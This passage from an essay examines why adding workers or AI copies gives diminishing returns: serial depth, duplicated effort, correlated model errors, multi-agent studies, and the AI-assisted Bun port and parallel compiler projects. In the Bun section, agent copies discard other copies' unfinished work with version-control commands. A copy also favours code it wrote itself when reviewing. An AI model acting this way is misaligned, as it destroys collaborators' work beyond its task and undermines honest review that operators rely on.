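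The handovers seem to have caused much of the trouble. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes to read what others had tried. The longest chain had 41 players and failed after nearly seven hours on one problem, probably because of an error in a single line of code that nobody could find in their ten minutes. Players did better when someone had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

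Because the players worked one after another, the relay couldn't show whether a group is faster than a person. It showed how hard it can be to pass a chain of reasoning from one person to the next, and the ten-minute limit made this much harder than usual. Suppose catching up takes eight minutes. A ten-minute turn then leaves two minutes for new work, so a problem with an hour of work left takes 30 turns, or five hours. With two-hour turns, one person could catch up and finish in 68 minutes. Employees usually stay on a project for months or years, so a company loses a far smaller share of its time to catching up.

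Ought (2020), the research organization behind the relay, also tried a task that people could work on at the same time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert picked quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step. Some judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim, and others judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim. The claim counted as true only if the judges, taken together, found every step likely to be valid.

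The main analysis covered 49 claims. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. When judges evaluated the separate steps of the fuller arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it classified 69 percent correctly. But Ought had chosen the rule for combining the judges' answers after seeing the data, to keep false acceptances rare. Two other rules classified 59 and 55 percent correctly.

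The judges could all work at once because each assumed the lower steps were correct, much as many workers can check a guessed chain of results simultaneously. But errors accumulate. If an argument has five sound steps and judges independently accept each one 85 percent of the time, they accept the whole argument only 44 percent of the time.

Other mistakes happened because a single step required more of the text than the judges could see. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favor called them "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that they were older, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, but that evidence was hard to fit into a short quotation. This task has little serial depth, since anyone can read a film review in a few minutes.

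A task can therefore be hard to divide without being deep. Neither experiment included a problem that takes one person months of thought, so they provide little evidence about the first premise. The record of inventions that clearly depended on earlier ones is still better evidence for it.

### Managers as processors

In the early 1990s the economist Roy Radner studied organizations by treating managers as computer processors. In his model, an organization has to find the total of N reports. In each period, a manager can read one number and add it to a running total. The number can come from a report or from a colleague who has already added up several reports. Like computing running totals, this task is very easy to divide.

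If P managers share the reports equally, they need N/P periods to add up their own shares. They then combine their totals in pairs, which halves the number of totals in each round. When P is a power of two that divides N, the whole job takes

N/P + log₂ P periods

| Managers | Periods to add up 1,024 reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 37 |
| 128 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 11 |

With 1,024 managers, each reads one report in the first period. They then need ten rounds to get from 1,024 totals to one.

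On this task the largest organization is 93 times as fast as a single manager, so adding people can bring enormous gains even if the second premise holds. But each period still lasts as long as a manager needs to read and absorb a report. If that takes an hour, the large organization needs 11 hours to use everything it knows, while a shopkeeper with two reports needs two hours. In this model, a bigger organization handles far more information but takes longer to react to it.

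Radner assumed that managers work at a fixed speed, so his model can't show whether real organizations are limited to the speed of their members. An organization can sometimes work faster than any one member, even when the steps of a job must be done in sequence. Suppose a job has four steps that alternate between chemistry and statistics. A chemist takes one day for each chemistry step and five for each statistics step, and a statistician the opposite. Either would need 12 days alone, but if each does the steps they are good at, they finish in four. The second premise is therefore true only if the organization's speed at each step is compared with that of the member who is fastest at that step.

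An organization can also keep a chain moving while some of its members sleep. Yudkowsky pointed out that a laboratory that shuts overnight must be limited more by its researchers than by its instruments. In particle physics and astronomy, by contrast, scientists schedule every minute on their equipment, so faster thinking would mostly mean more waiting. If each shift needed only an hour to catch up on the work handed over to it, three eight-hour shifts would give a laboratory that now shuts overnight 21 hours of progress a day instead of eight, a speedup of 2.6.

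Tools can make a much bigger difference. If people had talked without a pause for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks in sequence. Yudkowsky estimated that an ordinary 2013 processor could take about a hundred times as many steps in a day, although each step was far simpler than a remark. When someone can write a program for part of a chain, the pace of human thought no longer limits that part.

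When a computer speeds up some steps, the steps that still need a person limit the gain, as in Amdahl's law. One expert with the same computer would gain just as much, so the computer alone doesn't put an organization ahead of its best-equipped member. Organizations do have an advantage in making such tools, since no single person could design and manufacture a modern processor.

### Longer than a career

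Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 hours to follow a chain of thought. An organization that keeps good records can continue the chain after that person retires, so it can complete a task with a serial depth of 300 years, which no member could do alone. The task will still take about 300 years unless someone finds a shorter method.

Each new generation has to learn what the previous one found, though newcomers can study while their older colleagues continue the work. But if catching up takes longer each time, it may eventually take a whole career, and progress would end. That would limit what the organization could ever achieve, as well as how fast.

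Textbooks, summaries and specialization help prevent this. An engineer can use a transistor without repeating the experiments behind it. In the relay, some players spent their turns tidying the notes and writing down what to do next. A reader of the write-up suggested that one player in every few do only this job. That makes sense if one person's tidying saves several others from reading the whole history.

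Companies can also hire and train better people. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A larger pool helps, but a hundred times as many candidates add only about 1.3 standard deviations. Training can raise ability further. Hiring and training improve an organization's best members, but that doesn't mean the organization can outperform those members on a task it can't divide.

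### Changing the problem

The third premise is the weakest, because another method may have a much shorter chain of steps, as it does for sorting. Aircraft engineers can agree early on the weight of an aircraft and the thrust of its engines, then design the wings, engines and controls at the same time. If the parts don't fit, they revise their assumptions and do another round. If each round takes two months and the design needs six rounds, it takes a year. Better early estimates that halve the chain to three rounds would cut the time to six months, even though each round still takes two months.

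In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether people could collaborate online on a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks". Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* describes how he invited readers to solve one by posting comments. The first problem was the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which resembles a complicated version of tic-tac-toe, and the collaboration succeeded. Its success shows that a group can contribute to a problem even when there is no obvious way to divide the labor. It doesn't show that the group was faster, because nobody knows how long one good mathematician would have taken to find the same proof.

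Finding a divisible version of a problem is intellectual work too, and it may have a long serial depth. If a team spends a year looking for a way to save six months, it has lost time unless it can reuse the method. Some chains of sequential steps remain however people organize the work. Nobody has found a shortcut for the repeated squarings in Rivest's time-lock puzzle, and a doctor who wants to know how patients are doing five years after an operation has to wait five years.

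Existing organizations may lead us to overestimate what reorganization can do, because managers tend to take on work they know how to divide, such as designing an aircraft, and avoid work they don't. The successes of large companies are good evidence that many valuable tasks divide well, but they don't show what proportion of all problems do.

### With and without a deadline

Serial depth can't make a finite task impossible if the people working on it have unlimited time and can save their results. A permanent limit would have to come from a step that no member could take and no series of smaller steps could replace. That step might be an idea that nobody in the organization could have, or one that somebody has but the others can't recognize as good.

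AISafety.info suggests general relativity as such a case. Einstein developed the theory in successive steps from 1907 to 1915, and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him with the geometry. Nobody can say whether ordinary physicists could have done Einstein's part in smaller steps, given fifty years instead of eight. They might have failed if some step required one person to keep more in mind at once than any of them could. In that case the obstacle would have been the size of that step, and neither more time nor a shorter chain of steps would have removed it.

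Under a deadline, a limit on speed becomes a limit on what an organization can achieve. If a chain of dependent steps takes the best available people two years and they can't shorten it, a company with only one year can't finish, however many people it hires. A team playing chess at one second per move is an extreme case, since the players don't have time to tell one another what they have noticed.

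Some strategic decisions are like this, which gives some support to Arbital's comparison with Go. A chief executive who must answer a takeover offer by tomorrow can ask a hundred analysts for help, but can use only as much of their work as they can finish, combine and explain in a day. With a year, the company could commission studies, test its ideas in several markets at once and base its decision on the results.

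## Duplicated work and shared errors

A company that tests ideas in several markets at once learns less if two of its teams happen to test the same idea. The second team may add nothing, even if neither team has to wait for the other and talking takes no time or effort. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the economist Phil Trammell (2026), contrasts this with ordinary production. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least make twice as much, whereas a laboratory that does all its research twice gets a second copy of each discovery, which is worth almost nothing.

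### A hundred people and a hundred ideas

Suppose there are 100 equally good ideas, and 100 people each pick one at random without knowing what the others picked. The chance that one person passes over a particular idea is 0.99, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. On average, then, people try about 63 of the ideas and leave 37 untouched. With M ideas and n people, the average number tried is

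M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ)

Two hundred people would try about 87 of the 100 ideas, and 300 would try about 95.

People duplicate even more work when some ideas are fashionable. If 100 people each pick one of 100 ideas, and each person is as likely to pick from the ten most popular as from the other 90, together they try only about 48 different ideas.

Assigning each person a different idea removes the loss, because all 100 ideas get tried. But the assigner needs a complete list before work starts, and has to notice when two entries are the same idea in different words and know what people have already tried. This is easy for a list of filament materials but much harder in open-ended research, where many ideas occur to people only after they have seen earlier results. If some ideas are more promising than others, the assigner also has to judge which ones.

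People can also manage without an assigner if they choose one at a time from a public list of tasks, mark what they have taken, and all keep the list up to date.

Some duplication is useful. If a test misses the value of a good idea 30 percent of the time, two independent tests both miss it only 9 percent of the time. Unwanted duplication is one reason growth models include a parallelization penalty, an exponent that makes progress rise less than proportionally with the number of researchers.

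### Many attempts at one problem

Now suppose that everyone works on the same problem, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one success, 50 attempts have a 92 percent chance, and 100 attempts have a 99.4 percent chance.

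An average success rate can be misleading about how many problems repeated attempts would solve. An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time on half of all problems, and never on the other half, has an average success rate of 5 percent. But a hundred attempts at each problem would solve only half of them.

A correct attempt is also useless unless somebody can identify it. Programmers can run tests, and mathematicians can check a formal proof by computer. The check has to be very accurate when correct attempts are rare. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are correct, and the check accepts all of those but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Then only about half of the attempts it accepts are correct, and making more attempts doesn't improve that proportion.

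*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows what can happen without a check. At least one of 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. Random guessing would do about as well, since at least one of 15 random guesses on a four-option question would be right 98.7 percent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The vote did badly because the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

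Voting works much better when wrong answers are scattered. Suppose each attempt has a 40 percent chance of giving the right answer and a 20 percent chance of giving each of three wrong ones. By a bound in *PACE* (2026), 300 independent attempts will give the right answer the most votes at least 99 percent of the time, even though most of the attempts are wrong. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. For repeated attempts by one model, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) concludes that the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, so further attempts are wasted once accuracy reaches that level.

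### The effective number of workers

A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much shared errors reduce the value of a group. Suppose n workers each estimate the same quantity, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two workers' errors. It is 0 if one worker's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the group's average is then

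(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent workers, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The effective number of workers, meaning the number of independent workers whose average would be equally accurate, is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Workers | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

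With a correlation of only 0.1 between workers' errors, 100 workers count as about nine independent ones, and no number of workers can count as more than ten. One can think of each error as having a part that everyone shares and a part peculiar to the worker. Averaging cancels the individual parts, but the shared part stays however many people join.

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which can be written as a speedup of P / (1 + (P − 1)s) for P workers and a serial fraction s. The two limits have different causes and remedies, though. Faster workers would finish a serial step sooner but would make shared errors just as often.

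The effective number measures what a group gains by averaging, not how many ideas it can find or how fast it can write code. So a hundred workers with an effective number of nine may still do a hundred people's work on a divisible task.

### Thirty agents that count as one or two

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, extended the formula by letting the correlation change with team size. They assumed that in a team of N agents it equals c/N^β, which gives

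effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)/N^β)

If β is 0, the correlation is the same at every team size and the effective number can never exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but slowly. When β is 0.25, for example, a large team must grow to 16 times its size to double its effective number. If β is 1 or more, the effective number grows in proportion to the team.

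They tested the law on teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small open models such as Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. The agents answered arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard and four-option questions from MMLU-Hard and GPQA, the latter covering graduate-level science. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In one condition, the agents debated by reading one another's answers. In another, each agent saw only its own previous answer, and in a third, it saw other agents' answers to unrelated questions.

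Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated the effective number from how varied a team's final answers were. It ranges from 1, when all the answers agree, to N, when they all differ. The table shows the results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Questions | Debate | Own answer only | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |
| GPQA | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |

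For the debating teams, the fitted c was 0.85 on MMLU-Hard, 0.57 on GSM-Hard and 0.81 on GPQA, and β was practically zero, which limits their effective numbers to about 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2. On GSM-Hard without debate, c was about 0.33 and β about 0.26, so the effective number could keep growing. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to Qwen teams of two, three and five, its predictions for teams of seven to 30 were off by only 5.5 percent on average.

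The measure counts all agreement as redundancy, even agreement on the right answer, so these numbers are less alarming than they look. A team of perfect agents would score 1. On a question with four options, no team can score more than 4, even if its members guess independently at random. Better models seem to do worse on this measure because they agree on the right answer more often. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, got 87 percent of the MMLU-Hard questions right by itself, and five debating copies of it scored 1.02.

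Bertalanič and Fortuna also calculated the effective number from whether agents were right or wrong, which avoids the limit of four. On GSM-Hard, the correlation was 0.91 with debate and 0.69 when agents saw only their own answers, so 30 agents were equivalent to about 1.1 and 1.4 independent agents, respectively. The higher figure of 6.10 therefore mostly reflects varied wrong answers. Much of the correlation arises because some questions are harder than others for every copy. On MMLU-Hard, it was already 0.96 before the agents communicated. Adjusted for difficulty, the correlation was 0.74 with debate, 0.33 when agents saw only their own answers, and 0.04 when they saw unrelated ones, so debate seems to make agents fail together.

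Debate made little difference to accuracy. On GSM-Hard, a single agent answering once was right 10 percent of the time. Teams of 30 reached 26 percent with debate and 28 percent when agents saw only their own answers, so the gain came from reconsidering answers rather than from debate. On the other two datasets, teams gained at most about three points with or without debate.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a similar loss of independence. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 if each had only reflected on its own answer.

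Limiting how many colleagues each agent could read helped only in the short run. Agents that read two colleagues' answers in each of three rounds ended up agreeing about as much as agents that read one colleague's answers in each of six rounds.

Mixing models raised the effective number more reliably. Bertalanič and Fortuna built debating teams of 30 with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. The effective number rose from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard and from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA. Mixing raised the ceiling without removing it, because β stayed at zero in their fits, although they say that diversity "escapes the hard-ceiling regime". The law fits the mixed teams poorly. Its fitted value of c implies an effective number of 1.80 for the mixed MMLU-Hard team, compared with the 1.34 they reported.

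More variety didn't always produce more right answers. The mixed team answered 32 percent of GSM-Hard questions correctly, against 26 percent for Qwen alone, but only 45 percent of MMLU-Hard questions, against 58 percent. These comparisons are rough because the mixed teams answered fewer questions.

All the agents had the same role and no tools, and they answered the same question instead of dividing a job. The experiment is therefore good evidence against asking one model for 30 opinions, but it provides little evidence about 30 agents that write different parts of a program.

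### Do different models make different mistakes?

In an earlier and much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

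Some of this agreement would occur even among unrelated models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still made the same errors more often than these estimates predicted.

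Tieman and Markou also found a way to predict which pairs of models would share fewer errors. They had the models answer open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program could save by compressing two models' texts together, beyond what the mix of characters would explain. The excess of shared errors, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the texts' meaning predicted almost nothing by themselves. They didn't test whether a team chosen this way performs better.

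Shared errors matter a lot when developers use models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. The table shows their results on 400 pairs.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
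| Five open models, one prompt each | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All of these together | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining all 11 judges nearly tripled the effective number of judges, but their vote was slightly less accurate than the three strongest judges' vote because the extra judges were often wrong. On a second set, where the strong models had a smaller advantage, the combined group did best, with 71 percent against 68.

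Mistakes in the labels could explain part of the high correlation among accurate models. Suppose 3 percent of the labels are wrong and every model answers those questions correctly. The models would then all be marked wrong on the same questions, which would make up a large share of the errors for models with an error rate of only 8 percent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. For forecasts of future events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average error correlation among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77 and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If the 0.77 figure is taken at face value, any number of such models would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters. But even two perfect forecasters would have identical errors, because both would give 30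 percent to an event with a 30 percent chance, whether or not it happened. The human range also comes from another study, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

Agreement between different models can still be a useful sign that an answer is right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave a unanimous answer that was graded wrong on only six of 198 GPQA questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were right answers that the grading program rejected because of their format. The other four came from shared habits, such as giving an energy per mole instead of per gram.

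### Making copies differ

Copies of one model start with the same training, so they probably share even more errors. Trammell says that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects further training, including training while a model is in use, to eventually make teams of copies more diverse than teams of people, because neural networks are far easier to alter than brains.

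The small changes researchers have tried so far did little to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model in the same way but with different random numbers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second copy raised the group's effective number by only 0.11. On their main set of questions, judges with different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Training six judges to judge better lowered their average correlation from 0.174 to 0.153. None of these changes was meant to make the errors differ, so the results don't refute Trammell, but they suggest that a developer who wants diverse copies will have to train for diversity.

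Another way to reduce shared errors might be to give copies different information, such as different papers or the results of different experiments, so that they have different grounds for their conclusions. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect that different roles, tools and independent checkers would lower the correlation, but they didn't test any of these. They also warn that one model playing several roles may still conform.

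Giving each copy a different role is enough to prevent simple duplication. Someone with a list of 100 ideas can number the copies and tell each to test the idea with its number, even if the copies are identical. Assigning roles doesn't help if the right idea is missing from the list because none of the copies would think of it.

Copies that differ from the best version of a model may also be worse, which matters less if someone can recognize a success. Suppose 100 identical copies of the best version have a 30 percent chance of finding an idea, but they all find it or all miss it. A hundred varied copies that each have an independent 2 percent chance would find it 87 percent of the time. The varied group is far better if a reliable test can identify the right idea. Otherwise, its owner has about 98 wrong suggestions for every two right ones and would do better to ask a single copy of the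 best version.

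## What many copies of one fast model change

The shared training that makes copies of one model repeat one another's errors also removes most of the start-up time that Brooks described. Every copy has the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, so a new copy can use every programming language that the others can. But the weights don't include what the project's customer wants, how its program is arranged or what the rest of the team tried yesterday, so somebody has to write that down for the new copy to read.

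By Brooks's accounting, adding k newcomers to a project with T months left delays it if (k + 1)t + X exceeds kT, where t is the training time and X is the extra work of re-dividing and coordinating. With copies, no veteran stops work to teach, so the left side becomes kt + X, and t shrinks from a month to minutes or hours. In the twelve-person-month example, two human recruits delayed the project if X was more than three person-months, while two copies would delay it only if X was nearly six or more.

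### Reading instead of training

Reading still takes effort, even for a fast model. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks in early 2026 writing a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each session began in a fresh workspace with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent spent a significant part of the session getting oriented. This happened nearly 2,000 times, once for each session. To reduce the time it took, Carlini told the agents to maintain detailed notes and progress files. The agents read about 14 tokens for every token they wrote.

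Jarred Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for all the other copies. The agents read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote, counting text again each time they reread it.

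An operator can also give a new copy the entire context of a running one, meaning everything it has read and written so far. No human recruit can start with a colleague's memory of the project. But a context has a maximum length, and a copy that inherits another's reasoning also inherits its mistakes. Sumner withheld the context from copies that reviewed code and showed them only the changes, because he found that a copy was biased toward accepting code it had written.

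### Speed and number

Faster copies shorten the time a chain of dependent steps takes, which adding more copies can't do. The earlier 10,000-hour project had a serial depth of 500 hours and took 1,000 people at most about 510 hours. If we assume for illustration that each copy works 30 times as fast as a person, 1,000 copies would take at most about 17 hours.

Some steps take just as long however fast the worker thinks. A programmer has to wait for a large program to build, and a chemist has to wait for a reaction. Suppose such waiting takes up 100 hours of the 500-hour chain. The copies get through the other 400 hours in 13.3 hours. The 9,500 hours of work outside the chain take them another 0.3 hours, since all 1,000 share it. With the 100 hours of waiting, the project takes about 114 hours, which is only 4.5 times faster than 1,000 people, even though each copy works 30 times faster than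 a person.

| Workers | Hours, at most |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 510 |
| 1 fast copy | 430 |
| 10 fast copies | 145 |
| 50 fast copies | 120 |
| 1,000 fast copies | 114 |

A single fast copy finishes before the 1,000 people do. Going from ten copies to 1,000 saves only 31 more hours. More speed doesn't help much either, because waiting now makes up 88 percent of the schedule. Copies that worked 300 times as fast as a person would still need 101 hours. Halving the waiting instead would cut the total to 64 hours.

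Running tests or experiments in parallel can sometimes reduce the waiting. Bun's developers split its Linux tests into 60 parts that run on separate machines. A laboratory can also start an experiment before it knows whether the experiment will be needed. Suppose the 100 hours are 20 experiments of five hours each, and each experiment has two possible results that determine which experiment comes next. The laboratory can run one experiment together with both possible successors, then discard the successor it doesn't need. This completes two rounds in five hours, so the waiting falls to 50 hours, but the laboratory runs 30 experiments instead of 20. It only works if somebody can design both successors in advance.

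### One long attempt or many short ones

With a fixed amount of computing power, letting each copy reason for longer means running fewer copies. Suppose 40,000 tokens are available for a problem, and a test can identify a right answer. If a solution takes 4,000 tokens and each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time. If a solution takes 20,000 tokens of connected reasoning, attempts that stop at 4,000 will fail, and there are only enough tokens for two full attempts. With the same 30 percent chance each, at least one of them will succeed 51 percent of the time. The long attempts also take five times as long, because each copy has to write its tokens in order.

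The best choice therefore depends on how long a solution has to be. Longer reasoning did better in both the experiments cited by Liu and Preechakul's group and the arithmetic tests by Bertalanič and Fortuna, but neither settles whether it still does better when a reliable test, rather than a vote, selects the answer.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a related comparison on tasks that require tools. A single agent could take many turns, while each member of a team could take fewer. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams came in four kinds:

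- **Independent.** The members worked alone, and the system joined their outputs end to end.
- **Centralized.** A coordinator handed out work and checked the results.
- **Decentralized.** The members debated with one another.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinator led the team, but members could also talk among themselves.

The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
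|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams gained most on financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's filings while others studied its operations and the news. Centralized teams did best, at 81 percent above a single agent. On Minecraft planning, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

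The planning losses seem to come from dividing a job that was too small to divide, although Kim and colleagues blame the sequential nature of the task. In their example, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the item. A team assigned one member to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. Three steps make a short chain, so the losses are weak evidence of how a well-run team would do on a long one.

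It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens across the arrangements, with an average of 4,800 per attempt. But in their figures, centralized teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall, with less than a third as many successes per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, some of the gain on financial analysis came from extra computation rather than from dividing the work.

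They conclude that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent completes about 45 percent of the tasks. The table mostly fits this, except for office work. The statistical support is weaker than they claim. When they allowed for having only six sets of tasks, the effect of a strong single agent on the value of extra agents was no longer statistically significant. The result that remained significant was that all arrangements do better on tasks where a single agent does well. On the two sets of tasks added later, though, the 45 percent threshold gave the right prediction in 15 of 16 cases.

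The number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. Kim and colleagues infer that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too little of the computing budget left for reasoning. That follows only if the total budget stays fixed, and people who add copies usually pay for more computing power. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven.

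The study has other limits as evidence about large teams of current models. The single agents took only about seven turns per task, and two of the six task sets had just 20 tasks for each combination. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The results for independent teams don't show how well repeated attempts work, since the system never picked out the best output. The study also measured how often agents succeeded but not how long they took.

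### Half a million lines in eleven days

Large building projects have run for days instead of seven turns, although the accounts come from the people who ran them. The larger of the two described here is the port of Bun to Rust. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company hadn't yet released. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had caused crashes in Bun.

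The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. In May 2026, Sumner translated it in 11 days with about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that assign tasks to copies of the model. In a typical loop, one copy wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth corrected it. At list prices, the tokens would have cost about $165,000.

Two minutes into the full run, several copies used version-control commands that hid or discarded other copies' unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands. Giving every copy its own workspace would have filled the disk, so he divided 64 copies among four workspaces. At the peak, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

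According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first version of the code took about two days to write, and none of it worked. Rust's compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies fixed in about 12 hours because they could group the errors by file and work on all the groups at once.

Getting the program to run took most of the remaining time, and part of that work had to be done in sequence. The program had to start without crashing before it could run a test, and it had to run tests before anyone could see which ones failed. This is the serial debugging that Brooks described. Once the tests ran, the copies could work in parallel again. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, because different copies could repair different failures. Hardware also caused delays, such as when a slow search froze the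 disk for minutes.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which makes the port about 33 times faster. Most of that gain seems to have come from the number of copies rather than the speed of each one. Up to 64 copies ran at once, about 21 times the number of engineers. If all 64 had run throughout, each would have done only about 1.6 times as much per calendar day as an engineer, despite working through the night. The true figure is higher because 64 was the peak, and the year is an estimate for a project that nobody carried out. So many copies could help because a file-by-file translation involves a lot of work but only short chains of dependent steps.

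The new version passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform before Sumner merged it, and he reports that he skipped or deleted no tests. Users and developers later found 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one line did necessary work inside a kind of check that Rust removes from finished programs. Copies of the model had reviewed all of the code, so these faults show that reviewers from the same model can miss what the author missed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding tool, which independently confirms that the new version is in use.

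### Sixteen agents and one fault

Carlini's agents wrote their compiler from scratch, without internet access. The compiler came to 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no coordinator and did not message each other. To claim a task, an agent put a small file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another.

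Having each agent claim a task worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could pick a different failure. Later the agents tried to compile Linux as a single job. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes, so they got no further than one agent would have. The claiming system couldn't help because there was only one task to claim.

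Carlini's solution used GCC, an established, working compiler. In each trial, a program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system ran, the files built by the new compiler were not at fault. If it failed, the agent could hand more files back to GCC until it had narrowed down the cause. Each agent had different files, so the agents found different faults. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler built both of two particular files, and finding those took a further search.

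The agents could debug in parallel because GCC supplied correct versions of everything each agent wasn't testing, so none had to wait for the other parts to be fixed. These versions served the same purpose as the lucky guesses of a nondeterministic machine in the theory of computation, but they were reliable, so the agents wasted little work on wrong guesses.

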